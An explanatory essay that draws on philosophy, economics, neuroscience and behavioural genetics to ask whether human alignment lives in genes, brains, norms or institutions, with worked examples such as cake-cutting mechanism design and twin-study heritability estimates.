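# Where human alignment is implemented: genes, brains, norms and institutions, and what counts as implementing a value

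## The question of where human alignment comes from

Human alignment is the extent to which people act in ways acceptable or beneficial to others. Most adults keep most of their promises, pay for what they take from shops and leave strangers unharmed, often even when they could get away with doing otherwise. The word "alignment" comes from artificial intelligence. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines it as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. The researchers add that social norms and institutions make it "tolerably safe" to hand a task to another person, and that nothing comparable yet constrains AI systems. Some AI researchers have therefore begun to ask what makes people safe to deal with, and where it is located.

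In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field was neglecting its best evidence, human beings. Humans are the only known general intelligences with values, and some of them care about other people, animals or even diamonds. The diamond example criticises how colleagues had approached a standing problem in the field, which is how to specify a machine that wants as much diamond in the world as possible. Researchers had mostly studied this problem using idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope advised starting with people who already value diamonds, because whatever mechanism produces that value in them must exist and work, while one imagined for an idealised agent may do neither.

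Turner and Pope want a step-by-step account of how a growing person comes to care about something. They do not argue that machines will turn out fairly decent because people did. Turner also rejects "because evolution" as an answer, since natural selection explains how a behaviour arose but not how it works now. Supporters like to compare birds and aircraft. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also apply to machines that can.

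The comparison helps only if the mechanism is inside the person, as the mechanism that produces lift is in the wing. One commenter in an online discussion of human alignment doubted that much of it is in the brain, and attributed it to people having to negotiate with others of similar power. Gillian Hadfield, who trained as an economist and taught law for decades, places it in shared institutions in her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*. She holds that people in groups coordinate on common judgements of what is acceptable, and that the social processes that produce those judgements align the members. In her abstract for ICML, the machine learning conference where she first gave the talk, she calls getting self-interested people to do good to others "the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*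 (2024) similarly argues that societies work because they have ways of settling disagreements and keeping them from escalating, and that shared values alone would not be enough.

An example from Hadfield illustrates the disagreement. An employer pays a worker a dollar for each box carried across a room, then leaves, and a vase later appears in the path. A robot with the same reward and no experience of vases would knock it over. The worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield's explanation is that the worker imagines the consequences of breaking it: the employer might deduct the damage from the worker's pay or fire the worker, and other people would hear about it and stop inviting the worker to parties. But perhaps the worker dislikes breaking things that matter to somebody, and would walk round the vase even in an abandoned house. Both kinds of worker behave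 the same way in the employer's room. It matters where the alignment is because, in a place without courts, employers or gossip, the second would still avoid breaking vases and the first might not.

Both sides accept that brains play a part. When an audience member suggested that each person must carry a model of the shared norms in their head, Hadfield agreed. But she argued that the norms keep changing, as they did over mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, so a copy of anyone's model soon goes out of date.

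### Aligned with whom

"Aligned" is incomplete unless we specify with whom or what. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) finds the same alignment problem wherever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Two humans start out somewhat misaligned because each has their own values. A human can be aligned with at least four things: genetic fitness, another person, the norms of a group, and humanity at large.

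Fitness differs from other standards for human alignment because it has little to do with how people treat each other. A conqueror with hundreds of children, for example, is very successful by this standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a great success for natural selection, since by a rough count of gene copies our species scores more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. Critics answer that selection favours genes that gain in relative frequency, and that people knowingly pass up chances to spread theirs.

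The remaining three all concern other people, and a person can easily meet one without meeting the others. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* uses the example of a military AI attached to a platoon, which has a lieutenant and three or four squads, each with a sergeant and six to ten soldiers. Around them are a few hundred enemy troops and a few thousand civilians. A human soldier in the AI's place might obey the lieutenant, share her water and be willing to die for her squad. She would be aligned with one man and with the norms of a few dozen people, yet on his orders she may shell a village where thousands live. Even within the platoon, interests only partly match, because the lieutenant and the sergeants all want to win and survive but have separate careers to think of.

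A whistleblower is nearly the opposite case. Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that his company has hidden a fault in its brakes. He betrays his manager and breaks his colleagues' rule against talking to outsiders in order to protect drivers he will never meet. He may also be following the norms of a larger public that expects people to report such things, so whether he is "aligned with the norms" depends on which group's norms are meant. Norms can also be bad for everyone outside the group that keeps them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that in corrupt or clientelist settings people often experience bribery and favouritism as ordinary ways to get things done. An official there who takes the customary bribe and finds his cousin a job is doing what his circle expects.

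Alignment with humanity is the hardest of these to define, since humanity has no single set of wishes. Kazeev and Phan compare a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist, a nationalist, a party official and a devout traditionalist, and no conduct will please all five. They also argue that even coherent and widely held preferences can ruin a society, so pleasing people is not the same as benefiting them. Alignment with humanity can still mean something weaker, which is to refrain from serious harm to people in general, outsiders included, and sometimes to help them, though people will still disagree about which harms count.

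This limits what any one finding can establish. An experiment on why people give money to a stranger can help explain how people treat strangers, but not why soldiers obey or why engineers talk to the press.

### Behaviour, norms, institutions and values

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, often with some sacrifice by the person acting, such as giving blood. Researchers use the term loosely, and *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites an analysis in which more than 74% of articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism offered no relevant definition. Many psychologists require that the person intend the benefit, and some reserve the word altruism for a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. Someone who gives blood only to get the afternoon off work therefore does something prosocial in its effect but not altruistic in this sense.

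A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, usually backed by approval or punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples that include theft, promise-breaking and how close to stand to someone in conversation. Such rules can work without being written down. People who adopt a norm use it to guide themselves and to judge others. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) summarises, a social norm depends on two beliefs, roughly that others follow the rule and that others think one ought to follow it. On this account, people want to comply only if they hold both beliefs, so compliance should fade if they lose them. The prospect of approval or disapproval sustains the wish to comply.

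An institution is a structured social process, formal or informal, that settles and enforces what is acceptable. Courts and legislatures are institutions, and Hadfield also counts talk around a fire about who has been shirking, once it settles into a predictable pattern. Economists often define the term differently. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) borrows the economist Douglass North's definition, which includes laws, customs and norms together with the means of enforcing them. That usage is respectable, but it blurs the useful distinction between a norm and the process that settles and enforces it. In the hunter-gatherer camps that Hadfield describes, the norm is that anyone present when the food comes in gets to eat, whether or not they helped to collect it. The argument over whether a late arrival counts as present is part of an institution.

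*Alignment as Institutional Design* also holds that institutions influence people by changing their incentives. A property right, for example, makes theft less attractive than trade without making a greedy person less greedy.

Values are more abstract than norms. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* describes them as goals or priorities, such as equality, that guide a person's preferences across many situations. A person who has internalised a value acts on it even when nobody can observe, reward or punish them. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty road and posts it back anonymously, with the cash still in it, is probably acting on an internalised value. People can internalise norms in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research suggesting that a person may need self-control to *break* an internalised norm, such as the norm against breaking promises,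 whereas self-control is usually thought to restrain selfishness. The encyclopedia adds that the details are still unclear.

### Three games with money

Experimenters look for internalised values by removing observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants in cooperation games routinely cooperate even when they know that they are anonymous and will play only once. Researchers who study the psychology of norms explain this by the prosocial norms that participants have internalised. The experiments don't establish that explanation, because participants could also be acting on habits formed over a lifetime of being observed.

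In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would offer next to nothing in either game. According to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, people typically give about 30% in the dictator game and offer about 40% in the ultimatum game, where offers below 20% are likely to be refused. Experimenters run the two games side by side because the ten-point difference could show how much people offer out of fear of refusal. The 30% given in the dictator game could be kindness, but the design doesn't guarantee that.

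A public goods game has more players. Each keeps money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In the version in *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference*, groups of at least four people got 1,000 yen each, and the experimenter doubled the pot. With four players who all pay in everything, the pot holds 4,000 yen, doubles to 8,000 and returns 2,000 to each. If one of them pays nothing while the other three pay in full, the pot doubles from 3,000 to 6,000 and everyone receives 1,500, so the one who held back leaves with 2,500. In general, if player *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>*, that player ends with

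1,000 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + (2/4) × (the sum of all four contributions).

For each yen a player contributes, that player gets back half a yen and the group as a whole gets two. Each player therefore always earns more by keeping the money, but all four are better off if everyone contributes than if everyone keeps their money and ends with the 1,000 yen they started with.

Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that such games are poor instruments for measuring a trait. Experimenters have treated them as social thermometers, but often without defining the trait, so that generosity becomes whatever the dictator game measures. Early thermometers had a similar circularity, which physicists resolved by refining the instrument and the concept together. Jiménez-Buedo sees little sign of that joint effort here, partly because many researchers use the games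 to study something else, such as discrimination. The amounts given also vary with the set-up. In a large meta-analysis that Jiménez-Buedo discusses, dictators gave less when the stakes were higher and more when the recipient seemed deserving. On this view, the games remain useful for testing hypotheses. Giving away $3 of $10 is better evidence of how people behave in that experiment than of how kind they are.

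### The candidate answers

Researchers have proposed at least six kinds of answer to the question of where human alignment is implemented. More than one could be true at once, depending on what it means to implement a value.

- Genes: natural selection shaped human psychology for social life, and one influential hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the capacity to learn and enforce norms is itself an evolved adaptation.
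- Innate drives: Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, proposes an inborn "Approval Reward", a brain signal that makes it feel good to please people one admires, even when they are only imagined onlookers.
- Learned values: *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which its author expects to be wrong in many details, describes values as mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns from experience and ties to behaviour through reward and imitation.
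- Brain networks: particular regions or circuits produce prosocial choices, and *Multimodal Imaging to Identify Brain Markers of Human Prosocial Behavior* looks for their traces in people who have played 15 economic games.
- Norms and institutions: people behave acceptably because, as Hadfield has it, their groups maintain shared judgements about what is acceptable and punish departures from them.
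- No single place: alignment belongs to the whole arrangement of people, habits and rules, much as some norms, on a proposal by Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, may exist in no individual mind and emerge from repeated patterns of interaction.

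## What it means for something to implement a value

Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as they can get. Their parent has Bob cut it in two and lets Alice choose her piece. Bob expects Alice to take whichever piece looks bigger to her, so he makes the two as equal as he can, and both children are satisfied. The economist Eric Maskin (2019) uses this example in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation*. He calls a division fair if each child thinks their own piece is at least half of the cake. The parent can't simply cut the cake fairly herself because she doesn't know how the children see it, and the children, who do know, don't care about fairness.

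The division still comes out fair, and it would again tomorrow with another cake. Something here implements fairness, but it is hard to say what, partly because "implement" has several meanings. Philosophy of mind, neuroscience and economics each use the word in their own technical sense, and people often say that a factor implements something when they mean only that it makes the difference. A claim such as "morality is implemented in the brain" can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

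### Realization: carrying out a computation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. For the cake, the computational level is a function that takes two people's opinions of a cake and returns a division that gives each of them at least half by their own opinion. "I cut, you choose" is one algorithm for this. In another, the parent moves a knife slowly across the cake until one child shouts "stop" and takes the piece behind the knife. The machinery is a knife and two children, but two robots could take the children's place.

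Realization is the relation between machinery and the function or computation it carries out. It isn't enough that the system's physical states can be paired with the states of the computation and occur in the right order, because that condition is far too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun, one degree after another. If we label its first and third temperatures 0 and its second and fourth temperatures 1, the rock counts as computing 0101, like a circuit that keeps flipping its own output.

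Hilary Putnam turned this into a general argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs it step by step. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Label its seven one-minute stretches s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>7</sub>. Now take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Let physical state *a* be "in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>" and let *b* be "in s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>". The rock then goes through *abababa*, as the machine requires, and the same method works for any machine that takes no inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that, on a suitable interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, it is empty to say that a brain implements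 kindness, because a wall implements it in the same sense.

Chalmers answers that matching a single run is not enough. What defines a machine is its whole set of rules, each of the form (I, S) → (S′, O): on receiving input I in state S, go to state S′ and produce output O. A physical system realizes the machine if there is a mapping *f*, from physical states, inputs and outputs to the machine's, that meets the following condition for every rule:

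If the system is in a state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this causes it to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and to produce an output *o* with *f*(*o*) = O.

"Every rule" includes rules the machine never uses, and "causes" means that the step is reliable and would also have happened in other circumstances. The rock meets neither condition. Nothing in it corresponds to what the machine would have done from a state it never entered, and a passing cloud would have stopped it warming.

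As Chalmers concedes, the condition is still too weak for simple machines. Any object with a clock and a dial that stays where it is set meets the condition for every machine without inputs. Adding inputs helps, but not enough. A device that outputs zero whatever number it receives would, if given a dial and a record of its inputs, count as realizing a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. Chalmers therefore requires the states to have several parts, each in its own region of the system, which change in ways that depend on one another. A system that meets this condition without really performing the computation is still logically possible but physically infeasible. With three parts, it would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger after 100 steps.

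Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which any open system reproduces the trace of a program (the sequence of states it goes through on one run) over a limited time. Chalmers can accept that, since he distinguishes the trace from the program. Implementing a value surely requires more than reproducing a trace, because it also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. A cashier who gives correct change all morning may be honest or may have had no chance to cheat, and whether she is honest depends on what she would have done if she'd had the chance.

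Purely causal accounts of computation have trouble accommodating failure. If a calculator malfunctions and shows the wrong sum, such an account implies that it correctly computed some other mathematical function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these accounts with mechanistic ones, which require that the parts have the function of computing something specific, so that a malfunction counts as a mistake. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes fall short of values they really hold needs a similar distinction.

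### Constituents: the working parts

Neuroscientists who ask where the brain implements something usually want to find its working parts. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away from a touch on the head. The parts responsible include a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML, the neurons it signals to and some muscles, and much of the rest of the worm has nothing to do with it. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for telling which parts matter, called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as three conditions. Together they are enough to show that the activity of a component X is a constituent of what a system S does:

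- X is part of S.
- Some change to X's activity changes what S does.
- Some change to what S does changes X's activity.

To pass the test, a part must affect the behaviour when the part is changed, and must itself change when the behaviour is triggered. Oxygen is a background condition because starving the worm of it would stop the worm backing away, but touching the worm's head to make it back away doesn't change the oxygen supply. A by-product fails the test because it changes with the behaviour but doesn't affect it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which rises while people do mental tasks. Craver excluded it from the mechanism because people could still do the task if an experimenter prevented the rise.

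The idea of changing a part by changing the whole is puzzling, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts. The worm's retreat consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so nobody can alter the retreat first and then watch the neurons respond. Critics, including Baumgartner and Casini, concluded that the test was incoherent.

Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters never attempt anything so strange. They touch the worm's head, which starts the process, and record from the neuron while it runs. The revised test treats the phenomenon as a process with a start (the touch) and a finish (the retreat), and combines three experiments:

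- Touch the head while silencing the neuron, and the worm fails to retreat.
- Stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, and it retreats.
- Touch the head and record from the neuron, and the neuron fires as the worm retreats.

The neuron's activity must be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all three. For example, overstimulation can kill the neuron but a brush with a hair never will, so studying the neuron's death can't show how the worm responds to touch.

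A part that passes the test is a constituent, but a part that fails it may still be one. For example, removing one kidney doesn't change the concentration of the blood, because the other kidney compensates. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the axle between the pedals, but nobody can make the bicycle move by "stimulating" the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini object that a test that never rules anything out cannot show where a mechanism ends, and that it reduces the relation between part and whole to ordinary causation between start and finish. Their point about boundaries matters more here, because people who say that morality is not in some brain region, or not in the law, need a test that can rule things out.

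### Difference-makers: dials and switches

A difference-maker is a factor whose variation explains why two cases differ. A part can be essential to a mechanism without being a difference-maker. Every working radio has a power supply, so the power supply can't explain why one household is listening to jazz and another to the news.

In *Causation in Biology*, James Woodward (2009) examines how equally real causes can differ. One property he discusses is specificity. A radio's tuning dial and power switch both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the dial is more specific because it gives much finer control. It selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the radio on or off.

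Philosophers have since measured specificity in bits. They set the cause at random and calculate how much its setting reveals about the effect:

specificity = Σ p(*x*) p(*y*|*x*) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(*y*|*x*) / p(*y*) ]

Here *x* runs over the settings of the cause and *y* over the states of the effect. A dial that selects among eight equally likely stations scores log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. A two-position switch scores at most 1 bit. With the power off, the dial scores zero, so a cause's score depends on the state of the other causes.

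*Causal selection in context* (2025) describes accounts on which singling out one cause among many is at most partly a matter of taste. Investigators' interests play a part, but specificity is a general feature of causal relations and does not depend on which cause someone prefers. Woodward discusses two more such features, stability and proportionality. Stability is whether the relation still holds when background conditions change. Proportionality is roughly whether a description of the cause includes what matters to the effect and leaves out irrelevant detail.

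A claim about a difference-maker always involves a comparison, even if it is unstated. In a town with only one radio station, the on/off switch explains all the variation in what people hear, although every radio also has a tuning dial.

### Equilibrium implementation: rules for selfish players

Economists speak of rules, not brains, as implementing something. In his Nobel lecture, Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, starts with a goal and asks whether any set of rules would lead people to it. The rule-maker doesn't know what the people want, and the people don't care what the rule-maker wants. The definition has four ingredients:

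- A state θ, which includes everyone's preferences.
- A social choice rule *f*, where *f*(θ) is the set of outcomes that are best according to the goal in state θ.
- A mechanism *g*, which turns the strategies that people choose, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, into an outcome *g*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>).
- The Nash equilibria of *g* in state θ, which are the combinations of strategies from which nobody gains by changing only their own. If *u*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s payoff, then switching from *s*<sub>i</sub> to any other strategy, while the others keep to theirs, never raises *u*<sub>i</sub>.

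Write NE<sub>g</sub>(θ) for the set of outcomes that these equilibria produce. The mechanism *g* implements *f* in Nash equilibrium if

NE<sub>g</sub>(θ) = *f*(θ) for every state θ.

In words, whatever people happen to want, the outcomes that self-interested play can settle on are exactly the outcomes that the goal prescribes.

"I cut, you choose" meets this definition. Let *f*(θ) contain every division in which each child values his or her own piece at half the cake or more. Bob can always get half by cutting the cake into two pieces he values equally, so no equilibrium leaves him with less. Alice picks after the cut, so no equilibrium leaves her with the piece she likes less. Every equilibrium is therefore fair. Every fair division also results from some equilibrium. Suppose Alice plans to accept her share of that division, but to answer any other cut by taking whichever piece Bob prefers.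 Bob then can't gain by cutting differently, and Alice can't gain by swapping. She might not want to carry out her threat, but Nash's definition allows such threats.

A division can be fair in this sense and still be unequal. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Bob likes both equally, and he knows that Alice only wants chocolate. He can cut off a piece with slightly more than half of the chocolate and nothing else. Alice takes it, since it is worth more to her than the rest. Bob keeps nearly three quarters of the cake, and each child has at least half by their own valuation. The rules achieve fairness as defined, which may be less than people usually mean by "fair".

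Maskin proved in the 1970s that no set of rules can implement a goal unless the goal is monotonic. A goal is monotonic if an outcome it prescribes in one state is still prescribed after people's preferences change, as long as that outcome hasn't fallen below anything it used to match or beat in anyone's ranking. In Maskin's example, an authority picks one fuel for two consumers. In state 1, one consumer ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear power, and the authority's goal prescribes oil. In state 2, that consumer has swapped coal and nuclear power, the other consumer's ranking is unchanged, and the goal prescribes nuclear power. Since oil hasn't fallen in either ranking, any strategies that led to oil in equilibrium before are still an equilibrium, so the authority gets oil when it wants nuclear power. Dividing a cake fairly, by contrast, is a monotonic goal. If Alice's piece doesn't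 fall relative to Bob's in her ranking, it is still worth at least half the cake to her, and the same goes for Bob.

Groups of three or more have an advantage here. Rules work by leaving people worse off if they depart from the expected behaviour, and with only two people it can be hard to tell who did. Maskin points out that with three people, the offender stands out against the two who complied. In groups of three or more, monotonicity is then enough for implementation, together with a mild condition that no single person can block an outcome everyone else ranks first. The rules don't need a designer either, and some theorists regard social norms as equilibria that arose without one.

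### Whether outside things can be parts

Rules and other people are outside the head, and philosophers of mind have long disputed whether outside things can be part of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers started the dispute with their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Inga, who wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if something in the head would count as part of thinking, something outside that does the same job should count as well. They don't extend this to every book in a library, because Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it at once, and trusts it without checking.

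Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being coupled to a process is not the same as being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, which turns on the air conditioning and cools the room. The strip and the room are tightly coupled, but only the strip bends. Adams and Aizawa add that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give them meaning, which they think is not true of thoughts. Clark answers that the notebook only has to be part of a system that thinks, since no single neuron thinks by itself either.

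Both sides therefore need a way to tell a part from a mere influence, and some philosophers have turned to Craver's revised test. Baumgartner and Casini mention Smart's 2022 argument that when someone uses a wearable holographic device to predict a protein's structure, the device and its holograms are constituents of that person's thinking. They reject such uses of the test because it can't exclude anything. Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone proves little. The touch on the worm's head causes the retreat, yet Craver and colleagues place it outside the mechanism. But this doesn't show that constituents must lie inside the skin.

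What counts as part of a value's implementation depends partly on which phenomenon is being explained. According to Craver and colleagues, a mechanism is always a mechanism of something a worm does, not of the worm as such. Some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, don't belong to any one enclosed thing. If the phenomenon is Bob's own honesty, other people are outside it unless something like Clark and Chalmers's view that minds can extend beyond the body is correct. If the phenomenon is a fair division between two people, both of them are part of it even if minds don't extend in this way.

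### Where the cake's fairness is

Fair division is a function of two people's opinions, and Alice and Bob realize it together by following the rule. If Alice had preferred the piece with more icing, she would have taken it, and the result would still have been fair. A parent who cuts by eye and happens to please both children matches the function on one run only, as the rock does. Bob's brain realizes a different function, which is to make two pieces equal in his own eyes, and Alice's brain picks the piece she prefers. Neither brain has to represent fairness. Chalmers gives a similar account of Searle's "Chinese room", where a man follows written instructions for answering in Chinese. The man's brain implements one computation, and the arrangement of marks on paper that he works with implements another.

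The constituents are more scattered, and they probably include Bob's greed. If we blindfold Bob, he cuts badly and ends up with less than half. If we then guide his hand to the line he would have chosen, the division is fair again. When we leave both children alone, he compares the two sides before he cuts. His judgement of size therefore passes the revised manipulability test. His greed probably passes too, because he would cut carelessly if he didn't care how much he got, and that would make selfishness a working part of the mechanism that produces fairness. The kitchen light isn't a part, although the children need it to see, because starting to divide a cake does nothing to the light. The rule is a harder case. It stays the same while the children follow it, so their knowledge of the rule takes part in the process, rather than the rule itself. Alice's right to choose isn't part of Bob's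 character in the way that Otto's notebook might be part of his memory. Otto takes his notebook wherever he goes, but Bob will cut himself the bigger piece if he is paired with a sister who accepts whatever he hands her.

Which factor makes the difference depends on which cases we compare. Suppose the children next door are just as greedy and own the same kind of knife, but the elder one both cuts and chooses, and the younger one gets a sliver. The rule explains why one household has fair shares and the other doesn't, while Bob's view of the cake determines exactly where the cut falls. If every household on the street adopted the rule, it would explain none of the remaining differences in fairness, although each household would depend on it as much as before. Those differences might instead be due to how well the children see.

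In Maskin's sense, the rule implements fairness for any two people who want as much cake as they can get. Neither of them has to value fairness, and some kinds of goodwill would even make the division unfair. If Alice generously took the smaller piece, she would have less than half of the cake by her own estimate.

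## What genes contribute

Heritability, the standard measure of genetic influence, is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. It therefore concerns what makes people differ, but it is often read as showing where a trait is located.

### How twins give an estimate

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers put the excess down to genes. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, describe the usual way of dividing up the variation. A is the part due to genes, C is the part due to surroundings that make twins alike, and E is everything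 that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. If the three parts add up to 1, then

correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations.

Suppose researchers ask twins how often they help strangers, and the answers correlate at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40. The shared environment (C) accounts for none of the variation, and the unshared environment and measurement error (E) account for 0.60. If the fraternal twins' answers had correlated at 0.30 instead, heritability would be 0.20 and C would also be 0.20.

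The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. If teachers treat identical twins more alike because they can't tell them apart, the calculation counts some of the teachers' influence as genetic.

### Why heritability is not a location

Genes give almost everyone two hands. Most people with fewer lost a hand to injury or illness, or something disturbed their growth in the womb. Genetic differences therefore explain very little of the variation in how many hands people have, so the trait's heritability is close to zero. An inborn reluctance to kill that everyone had to the same degree would also have almost no heritability.

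Norms can raise or lower heritability. In a hypothetical village, people give varying amounts to a common fund. Genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and differences in upbringing contribute 6, so heritability is 4/10, or 0.40. If a new school then gives all the children the same moral education and removes 4 of the 6 units due to upbringing, heritability rises to 4/6, or 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed. If the village then fixes the contribution at one amount and punishes anyone who pays less, everyone pays the same. With no variance left, heritability is undefined. The norm now produces the behaviour, but a twin study in that village couldn't detect the norm's effect, because all the twins live under it.

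Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, build this dependence into a theory that predicts how social factors, such as how fast innovations spread, change heritability estimates. Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, think this analysis could help test a bolder hypothesis, that cultural adaptation is replacing genetic adaptation in the long run.

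Natural selection can lower heritability too. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* that strong selection on a trait tends to use up the genetic variation in it. A disposition that was vital to our ancestors may therefore be barely heritable today.

### Twin results for trust, altruism and cooperation

Kleppesto and colleagues surveyed Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, including 708 complete pairs. They estimated heritability at 0.25 for trust in other people (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40) and 0.32 for altruism (0.11 to 0.46). Shared upbringing accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in each, and possibly none. The altruism estimate comes from five questions about specific acts, such as donating blood or giving money to a stranger, and answers to the five were only weakly correlated.

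Other estimates of the heritability of trust are far apart. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, studied 1,012 Dutch twins and relatives and got 5%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, got 57% from more than 7,000 British twins. Unreliable answers can't fully explain the low Dutch figure, since a separate group gave fairly consistent answers when tested twice, two months apart. But the Dutch questionnaire asked about "most other people" in the respondent's own surroundings, whereas the Norwegian one asked about people in general, and the British twins were teenagers. There is probably no single number for the heritability of trust.

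Even small changes to the task can affect how much of the variation in behavior genes explain. In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* (2017), female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genetic differences explained some of the variation in sending but none of the variation in taking, which was associated with the twins' shared upbringing.

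Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, estimated that genes account for about 20% of the variation in giving money away. Hiraishi and colleagues cite an estimate of 42% for responses in the ultimatum game. Their own experiments used a public goods game for groups of four. Each player first chose a contribution without knowing what the others had paid in, then said how much they would contribute for each possible average of the others' contributions. In the first experiment, estimated heritability was 6% for the uninformed choice, 8% when the others gave little and 13% when they gave a lot. In the second, which ran online, the corresponding estimates were 22%, 16% and 26%.

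The rise fits the idea that people inherit different tendencies to repay cooperation with cooperation, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 127 complete pairs took part in the first experiment and 86 in the second, and the interval around the 26% runs from 2% to 52%. The raw correlations for the uninformed choice in the first experiment show how unreliable estimates from such small samples can be. Identical twins correlated at 0.05 and fraternal twins at −0.45, so the simple formula gives 2 × (0.05 + 0.45) = 1.0. That would make the choice entirely genetic, even though identical twins hardly resembled each other. Hiraishi and colleagues used a statistical model that avoids such absurd results, but the small samples still limit its precision.

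Seventy-three people played in both experiments, about three years apart, and their uninformed choices correlated at only 0.24. Since people's choices predicted their own later choices so poorly, they were unlikely to predict their twins' choices well. Low heritability in a game like this may only mean that one round is a poor measure of a person.

### Searching the genome

Twin studies infer genetic influence from family resemblance but don't identify any genes. A genome-wide association study tests directly whether people with different versions of a stretch of DNA also differ in some trait. Burgos Sequeros, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide association study of social trust in 33,882 Danish blood donors*, tested more than 17 million common variants for association with the donors' answers to three questions about trusting others. So many tests will produce some low *p* values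 by chance, so the researchers accepted an association only if its *p* value was below 5 in 100 million.

Among the first 25,819 donors, one region, inside a gene called *PLPP4*, passed. The association disappeared in 8,063 other donors, who had answered the same questions a year later, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign. When the researchers pooled both groups, *PLPP4* no longer passed. A variant on another chromosome did, but without support from the variants around it, so neither finding is secure.

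Common variants together accounted for 6% of the differences in trust (95% interval 2.1% to 9.9%). That is well below most twin estimates, partly because this method misses rare variants and perhaps partly because twin studies overestimate genetic influence. Even the 6% may not come entirely from the donors' own biology, because trusting parents may both pass on their genes and raise their children to be trusting. That would link the genes to trust even if they had no effect inside the child. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random.

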